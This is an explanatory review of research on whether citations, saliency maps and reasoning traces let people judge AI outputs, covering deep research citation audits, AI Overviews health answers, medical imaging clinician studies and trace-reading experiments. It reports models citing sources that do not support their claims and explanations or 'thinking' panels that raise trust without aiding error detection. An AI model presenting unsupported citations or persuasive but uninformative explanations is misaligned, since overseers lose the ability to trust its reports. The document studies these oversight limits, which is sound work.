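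A working link then becomes a weaker cue, because nearly every citation has one, whether or not it supports the claim. In Jeong's test of AI agents that search biomedical databases, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper, but 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. The 15.9% figure is based on an AI model's ratings, and ratings by a second model from a different family gave 10.6%.

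### Whether the source supports the sentence

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, define citation accuracy as the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the statement that cites it:

citation accuracy = Σ C_ij · S_ij / Σ C_ij

C_ij is 1 if statement i cites source j, and S_ij is 1 if source j supports statement i. Both are 0 otherwise. The sums run over every pair of statement and source, so the numerator is the number of accurate citations and the denominator is the total number of citations. The worked example is an answer with seven statements and five sources.

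| Statement | Source it cites | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No |

Four of the seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 57%. Statement 3 fails because no source on the list supports it. Statement 6 has support on the list, but the answer cites the wrong source, so a reader who followed the link would wrongly conclude that the evidence was missing.

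A second measure, citation thoroughness, is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of pairs in which a source supports a statement. The example has ten such pairs, so thoroughness is 4/10. A system can raise its citation accuracy by citing only when the match is obvious, but this leaves other statements without a citation.

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the citation accuracy of five deep research systems ranged from about 50% to 79%. These systems are now old, and the AI model that judged whether sources supported the claims agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62).

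In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited research reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but only 47.7% of its claims were supported. A reader who only checks whether the linked page is on topic will therefore miss most of the unsupported claims.

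### What happens when a model searches more

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their search tools before writing. The table shows the share of citations that led to a relevant page and the share that supported the claim.

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4, relevant | GPT-5.4, supported | Claude Opus 4.6, relevant | Claude Opus 4.6, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
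| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Relevance barely changed, but support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which information came from which source as the material grows. If so, a report based on a long search may look better researched but have less reliable citations.

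Their scoring method could also explain some of the fall. When a passage ended with a citation, they applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences. A longer report might have more sentences that the citation was never meant to cover, and each would count as unsupported. The samples may also have been small. The paper doesn't give the number of claims at each depth, and 78.6% could be as few as 11 out of 14. The decline was steady in both models, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

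### Whether supported answers are more accurate

Even if a model's citations always supported its claims, a reader would still need to know whether supported claims tend to be true. Agnoli and colleagues measured both support and truth in Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health questions for which physicians have written marking schemes. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. Of these overviews, 9.4% cited nothing, and the rest cited 8.5 sources on average.

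To measure support, the researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. Only about half of the 24,060 statements could be scored. Another 20.8% contained factual claims without a citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements whose cited pages the software couldn't fully read. A program called HallOumi compared each scorable statement with its cited pages and counted it as supported if the pages backed at least half of its factual sentences. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. None of the cited pages contained that advice.

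HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements, but it was too strict. Human coders judged 100 statements themselves and found 67 supported and 33 unsupported. HallOumi agreed on 51 of the 67, a sensitivity of 76.1%, and on 30 of the 33, a specificity of 90.9%. Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct the estimate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

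= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the scorable statements. Because the correction depends on only 100 human judgments, the true figure could plausibly range from 45.3% to 68.6%.

GPT-4.1 graded the quality of each overview using the physicians' marking scheme for that question. A scheme might award seven points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or deduct eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They earned 39.3% for the two combined, which the researchers call the clinical score.

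Better-supported overviews were barely more likely to have higher clinical scores. Across 2,973 overviews, Spearman's rank correlation between support and clinical score was 0.01, where 1 means the two measures put the overviews in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. The correlation was also 0.01 for accuracy alone, and it was 0.06 among short questions, which are closer to ordinary searches. By a rough calculation, the better-supported of two randomly chosen overviews would have the higher clinical score about 50% of the time with a correlation of 0.01, and 52% of the time with one of 0.06. Overviews with citations also scored no higher than those without any (39.2% and 40.4%).

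### How the correlation can be near zero

One explanation is that the model answers from memory, using what it learned in training, and then finds citations in a separate search. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 statements, and finds a supporting page for 60 of them regardless of which are right. Then 54 of the 60 supported statements are right, and so are 36 of the 40 unsupported ones. Both groups are 90% right, so a reader who rejected every unsupported statement would lose 36 right ones to avoid 4 wrong ones. Jeong's vaccine example fits this pattern. Agnoli and colleagues can't confirm the explanation, because they did not compare the overviews with answers the same model wrote without searching.

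Faults in the sources could also weaken the relationship, because an overview that faithfully repeats an outdated page is well supported but may still be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found that clinical scores rose slightly when the cited pages met criteria for credibility, such as having a qualified author or a recognised institution (a correlation of 0.10). But scores fell slightly when the pages met criteria for transparency, such as giving dates and references (−0.05), so readers could not have relied on these signs either.

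The physicians' scoring schemes probably also help explain the near-zero correlation, because 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for leaving something out and only 11% for saying something wrong. An overview can have a good source for every sentence and still omit the symptom that should send a patient to hospital, and its citations can't reveal that omission. The correlation is therefore strong evidence that citation support is a poor guide to whether a health answer is good enough to act on. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular supported sentence is true, because the researchers compared whole overviews and did not check each sentence.

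For 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

### Limits of automated grading

Measurement errors push a correlation towards zero, and both measures here contain many. HallOumi disagreed with the human coders on 19 of 100 statements. The average overview had about four scorable statements, so one mistake could change its support rate by 25 percentage points. But noise alone is unlikely to hide a strong relationship. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the correlation is 0.05. Even if only 30% of the variation in each measure were real and the rest were random error, that limit would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.17.

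GPT-4.1's marks are harder to assess. It agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, but that test used only the 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many questions. About 85% of the criteria in the study were specific to one question, and the test didn't measure how well GPT-4.1 marks those. The physicians also wrote their marking schemes for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews, so the overviews may have scored low on completeness partly because they are shorter.

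Estimates of support also vary widely with the questions and the judge. Agnoli and colleagues cite another 2026 audit of AI Overviews, on non-medical searches, that found only 11% of claims unsupported. They point out that its questions were much simpler and that it used a different AI model to judge support. Researchers would need to run both methods on the same answers to tell how much of the gap comes from health questions being harder and how much from the judges.

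## Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that influenced a model's output. On a chest X-ray, it is usually a coloured patch over the area that raised the model's score for a disease. In text, it highlights the influential words, whereas uncertainty shading marks words the model is unsure of. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, describes a common purpose of these maps, which is to let people judge whether the AI's output came from the appropriate area of the image or an irrelevant one. A map can serve that purpose only if it depends on what the model has learned and looks different when the model is wrong.

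### How a gradient map is made

An image classifier turns the pixels of an image into a score for each class it knows, such as "pneumonia". The simplest saliency map shows how much one of those scores would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a class score S and a pixel x_i, the value on the map is the gradient:

E_i = ∂S / ∂x_i

Suppose the score for pneumonia is 4.00, and brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises it to 4.02. The gradient at that pixel is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels at once. The software can then ignore the plus and minus signs and draw the largest values as the brightest points.

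The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much that pixel contributed to the score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) considers a model with only two inputs, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and 1, the map is (3, 1) for every image, including one in which the first pixel is black (zero) and added nothing to the score. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value corrects this. Another method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. This helps when the score has levelled off, so that small changes to an important pixel no longer affect it.

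### Grad-CAM

Doctors are more likely to see a smoother kind of map called Grad-CAM. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, appearing in 20 of them.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. By that layer, the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. Each cell holds many numbers, called channels, which record how strongly different learned patterns appear there. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trains a chest X-ray classifier that reduces an image of 320 × 320 pixels to a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 channels.

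The first step is to give each channel k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel over all N cells:

α_k = (1/N) · Σ_i ∂S / ∂A_k(i)

Here A_k(i) is the value of channel k in cell i. The second step is to add up the weighted channels in each cell and replace negative totals with zero:

L(i) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i))

Suppose there are two channels, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it appears on the map. A cell with values 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which the software sets to 0. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and lays it over the image in colour. The smooth edges of the coloured patch come from this stretching, so they don't trace the outline of a tumour.

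### What a map leaves out

A Grad-CAM map shows which areas of an image raised the score for one class. It doesn't show which property of an area mattered, such as its shape, texture or density. It also doesn't show why the model preferred one class to another. A map for "sports car" might highlight the wheels, which would raise the score for most other kinds of car too. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) sorts maps into types by whether they explain the score for one class or the preference for one class over another.

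Saliency maps also don't usually show how confident the model is. Researchers often rescale each map before displaying it, so a weak prediction can produce as vivid a patch as a strong one. A surgeon quoted in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* said, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Surgeons in that study gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score of all the techniques they tried.

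Many networks compute a class score, S, by averaging the final grid and taking a weighted sum of its channels. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in these networks, the cells of the saliency map add up to S − b before negative values are set to zero, where b is a constant. The map therefore spreads the score over the image and contains no separate evidence that the score is right.

### The randomisation test

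Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They replaced the weights of trained networks, the numbers a network learns in training, with random ones. They started at the output layer and worked down until all the weights were random, redrawing the maps at each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't explain how the trained network recognised one.

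| Method | How it differs from a plain gradient | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses a late layer of the network | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Multiply by the pixel values | Map looks similar, but the pattern of positive and negative values is lost |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values on the way back through the network | Map hardly changes |
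| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes |

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as a reader would expect from a working model. Maps from the methods that failed also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model. People can therefore find a map convincing just because it traces the object in the image.

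Later papers disputed how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images, because almost any map will highlight a single object on a plain background, whatever the model has learned. The paper therefore trained models to name one of two objects in a picture, such as a digit and a shape, and ignore the other. On this task guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation, but that results depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

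These replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but they don't make a map's appearance a better guide to whether it reflects the model. Passing the test also does little to show that a method's maps can reveal wrong predictions. Grad-CAM passed in Chapagai and colleagues' networks, where replacing only the final layer's weights left almost no correlation with the original maps, but its maps were close to useless for finding errors.

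### Whether wrong predictions have odd maps

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) measured how well seven kinds of saliency map locate disease. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group marked the same images for a human benchmark. One measure was overlap, the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. The other was the hit rate, the share of maps whose strongest point fell inside the outline.

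Grad-CAM was generally the best saliency method, but its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. It did worst on small, scattered or irregularly shaped findings. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2% worse. It outlined two findings better than the radiologists did, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

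Saporta and colleagues calculated these figures only for findings that the model had correctly detected, so a map can miss the finding even when the prediction is right. The model was excellent at detecting medical devices such as tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the strongest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of correct detections. An overseer who rejected every prediction whose map peaked in the wrong place would have rejected nearly two-thirds of them. Saporta and colleagues couldn't tell whether the maps were wrong or the models had relied on something other than the device.

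Chapagai and colleagues tested directly whether maps can identify wrong predictions. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran them on new X-rays from the NIH, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms. The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

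E = (share of the map inside the chest area) / (share of the image that the chest area covers)

If 90% of a map falls on a chest that covers 60% of the image, E is 1.5. If the map is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. The table gives the AUROC of E and of the model's confidence for separating correct findings from false alarms.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map score, DenseNet-121 network | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
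| Map score, ViT-B/16 network | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Confidence, DenseNet-121 network | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Confidence predicted correctness only modestly, but better than the saliency map did at all three sites. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's findings cut the share that were false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the best map scores cut it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting findings by map score was slightly worse than keeping them all.

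The better result in Hanoi probably came mostly from a different mix of diseases, since the median AUROC within individual findings there was only 0.53. An error detector that combined map scores with confidence was fitted on NIH cases, where predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi the opposite was true, so including the map scores made the detector worse there.

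Checking whether a map concentrates on the chest is a crude test. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's reported findings had a map that scored below 1, so nearly all the maps passed, whether or not the finding was correct. A radiologist could apply a much stricter test, such as rejecting a map that highlights the heart when the model reports a collapsed lung. But that requires knowing where the disease is or would be, and a radiologist who can see that may not need the map to check the answer.

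*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advises radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap extends beyond the edge of the tumour. That may be reasonable for a tumour with a visible edge, but Chapagai and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital should test any such rule on its own patients first.

### Whether people can spot errors with explanations

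Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier evidence that explanations help. In the studies they reviewed, people with an explained AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so anything that made people defer to the AI would have looked like an improvement. In one study, people alone spotted 51.1% of deceptive reviews, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

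The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. In the full study, 1,626 people judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written reasons for the logic questions, not image maps. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence.

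People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve performance further. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, mainly because they made people more likely to accept its answers in both cases.

In a pilot study with beer reviews, the researchers also highlighted the words that supported the other answer. This reduced the extra reliance on wrong advice, perhaps because people who saw only the highlighted praise at the start of a review could miss a negative ending.

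*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran similar tests with images and nearly 1,000 participants. It compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to explain themselves, one with heatmaps and two by matching parts of a picture to parts of training images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were in the prediction. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

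In the other task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Kim and colleagues give 40% as an example success rate, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations provided some information, but not much. The researchers hid the class names and used bird species for much of the study to keep people from using what they already knew. An overseer who knows the subject could do better, but some of that advantage would come from their knowledge, not the map.

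*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. That criticism applies more to the confidence ratings than to the four-way choice. Participants still liked explanations, and wanted a model to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would give them up.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that saliency maps helped people classify photographs no more than seeing the most similar training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the AI alone. This doesn't show that the maps caused the worse results, since people who know little about dogs may overrule a good model whatever they see. The standard automatic scores for maps also correlated poorly with how well people did when using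 the maps.

Developers also use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on a spurious signal, a feature that happens to accompany the right label in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to depend on such signals. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what signal to look for, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that models relied on a spurious signal when they didn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations detect spurious signals and concludes that some may detect unknown ones.

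### Clinicians shown a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether saliency maps protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each participant saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw saliency maps.

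| | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

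The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a warning, but clinicians either didn't notice it or didn't know what it meant. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows only a location, so the clinician has to guess that the model is responding to the density of the bone there.

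Another experiment, run in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation for advice given to 220 US physicians. Some saw a local explanation, which explains the case at hand, in this study by drawing boxes around the important areas of a chest X-ray. Others saw a global explanation, which used a typical X-ray of the disease to show how the system makes decisions. Radiologists wrote the advice and prepared both kinds of explanation to imitate a good AI system. The advice was correct in six of each physician's eight cases.

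When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Physicians also accepted advice with boxes more quickly, whether or not it was correct. Boxes were better for a system that is usually right, but neither explanation prevented most of the errors physicians made when the advice was wrong. Because every physician saw some explanation, the experiment can't show whether boxes were better than none.

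### Reviews and trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence suggests that heatmaps improve clinicians' opinion of an AI system more reliably than they improve clinicians' accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies of all kinds of explanation for medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. Two of them found that they did, and neither used ordinary heatmaps.

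The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but this figure probably overstates the benefit of the explanations. One of the 23 involved 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the extra 0.8 points with the map were not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the map, 31% were incorrect.

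Other careful studies in the review were no more encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when given more detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, than when given the AI's output alone. Grad-CAM maps and AI predictions did not change the diagnoses of 45 emergency physicians who used them during routine work. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, although researchers had drawn those heatmaps by hand. An eye-tracking study found that physicians did not spend more time looking at the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

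*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review that isn't limited to images, found similarly mixed results. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured it, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

Most of these studies are small. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and only eight had a low risk of bias. The studies differed too much to combine into one statistical estimate. Developers of new maps still sometimes rely on opinions alone. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether a map gave enough information and made them trust the model's classification. These ratings don't show whether the students could tell when the classification was wrong.

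### Where maps have helped

Saliency maps seem most useful when the reader is looking for something with a definite location in the image and can inspect that location. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scan images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The maps were unusually precise, with the strongest point on the tumour 91% of the time. But some of the improvement could come from the radiologists having already seen the images.

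*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found that one type of explanation helped readers catch the AI's mistakes about individual tumours, because they could look at each one. Staging means working out how far a cancer has spread, which requires a doctor to combine findings from several parts of the body. The explanation didn't help readers judge whether the AI had combined these findings correctly.

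Maps lose this advantage when they mark the wrong places. In a prostate MRI study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, ten radiologists found the maps hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly for this reason. Finer maps may help. In another study, with 16 clinicians, maps from earlier layers of the network led to higher accuracy than coarser maps from later layers.

A saliency map that correctly marks a small tumour helps a doctor who had overlooked it, so much of the maps' benefit may come from people accepting correct advice. The benefit of highlighting hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment also came from people accepting more of the AI's correct advice.

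To help people reject wrong advice, an explanation may need to give them something to compare. Ud Din and colleagues describe a "judicial" format that presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, much as Bansal and colleagues highlighted words supporting each of two answers. In a test with only ten clinicians, the judicial format improved their accuracy and helped them match their trust to the quality of the advice.

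## Reasoning traces

Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text, before they answer. This tends to improve accuracy, especially in mathematics, and gives an overseer something to read. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, shows its full trace, including false starts and second thoughts, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary. Both resemble the working a teacher reads in an exam to see whether a pupil understood the problem, but so does a post-hoc explanation, which a model writes to justify an answer it already has.

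### Whether traces help people spot wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested all three on people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

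There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the full trace, and the third saw a summary of it in under 250 words. For the fourth, another model, DeepSeek V3, gave reasons to think each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the fifth, the same model gave reasons for and against each answer. The table adds discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c), calculated from the published acceptance rates.

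| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept answers whether or not they are right. They say only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces don't fit this conclusion. People who saw the full trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong ones almost exactly as often. They also had the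 highest d′ of the five groups. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation slightly better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, but acceptance of right answers rose by 13.6.

The paper also reports "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. According to its introduction, traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But in its results, the answer-only group had the highest false trust, at 47.3%. The rate was 41.9% for the full trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation.

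However, the sample is too small to show that traces help. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If the judgments were independent, the 0.42 advantage in d′ for traces over answers alone could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.93. Traces could lower the acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 14 points or raise it by as much as 14. The real uncertainty is larger because each person made eight judgments and half of all the judgments concerned the same four problems. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these comparisons. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 75 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.42, and thousands to detect a difference between the full trace and the two-sided explanation.

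People who said they could not solve a problem are the most like an overseer who can't check the answer. On those problems, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full trace, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. These figures rest on even fewer judgments, but there is again no sign that traces do harm.

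### Traces that seem helpful

After each judgment, people who had seen a trace or explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts for the full traces.

| | Reader found the trace helpful | Reader did not |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged | 113 | 87 |
| Answers that were right | 62 (55%) | 38 (44%) |
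| Answers the reader accepted | 98 (87%) | 31 (36%) |

Whether a trace seemed helpful only weakly predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.56. Answers with traces that people rated helpful were 11 points more accurate than the others, but people accepted them 51 points more often. Part of the gap in acceptance may arise because people rated the trace after judging the answer, and might have called it helpful because they had just accepted its conclusion.

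People found the one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full traces. A different model wrote those explanations afterwards, so they did not record how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers. The AI was right about equally often whether people found the explanations helpful (51%) or not (47%). A reader's sense of having understood the model is therefore a poor guide to how the model worked and whether it was right.

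### Which mistakes readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted mistakes in a model's reasoning to find out what readers miss. They showed each of 800 online workers one image with a short description of a situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and step-by-step reasoning for the verdict. Some of the reasoning had no errors, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

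| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | d′ against clean reasoning | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

Readers can notice a missing step only by working out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would not really be a mistake. But missing steps matter in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine ordinary explanations from six models, it found missing steps more often than contradictions or inventions.

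AI checkers had the same weakness, and the wording of their instructions made a large difference. A checker given a general request to look for errors found 31% of the missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean reasoning. When its instructions described the three types of error, it found 79% with the same false alarm rate, which raised d′ from about 0.35 to 1.65. Instructions that focused on missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker then wrongly flagged half of the clean reasoning, and d′ fell to about 1.28. Park and colleagues did not test whether describing the types of error would also help human readers.

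The researchers also varied the tone, adding phrases such as "without doubt" to some versions of the reasoning and words such as "might" to others. Readers reported an error 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

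These averages are hard to interpret because they seem to include the clean reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm. The three kinds of flawed reasoning alone would average about 58%. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, as readers became less inclined to report errors of any kind. The effect was strongest for missing steps, so readers probably overlooked some real errors too. But the averages don't show that a confident tone made readers worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

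Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and negatively but less strongly with reporting an error (−0.45). Readers who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, close to the 3.23 from readers of clean reasoning, while those who reported one rated it at 1.99. Part of the 0.82 must come from asking the same person two similar questions in a row. The correlation also doesn't show whether agreement or trust came first, since reasoning that seems sound could lead to both. It is consistent with the trivia tournament, in which an AI's agreement with a team made the team much less likely to change its answer.

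None of this measures whether readers could spot a wrong verdict. Park and colleagues paired each kind of reasoning with verdicts that matched the standard answer and verdicts that contradicted it, so flawed reasoning was no more likely to come with a wrong verdict. Readers also have their own opinions on moral questions, but they may have none about the answer to a physics problem.

### Thinking as a sign of effort

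Some of a trace's appeal may have little to do with its steps. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a difficult feeling. One group watched a five-second "thinking" panel in which the chatbot said it aimed to give expert, evidence-based guidance. Another group saw a panel in which it said it aimed to be empathetic, and a third saw no thinking. GPT-4o then wrote the advice for every group from the same instructions.

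People who saw the expert version rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from those who saw no thinking (p = 0.033). They did not rate it as significantly more competent. The empathetic version made the chatbot seem warmer. People who saw no thinking tended to say the chatbot made minimal effort, while some in the other groups believed it had taken time to consider their problem.

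The group that saw no thinking text also received its advice without the five-second wait, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the delay. Nobody scored the quality of the advice. But the panel contained only a statement of good intentions, written on request, and it still raised trust. A developer could add such a panel to any chatbot, even one that gives bad advice.

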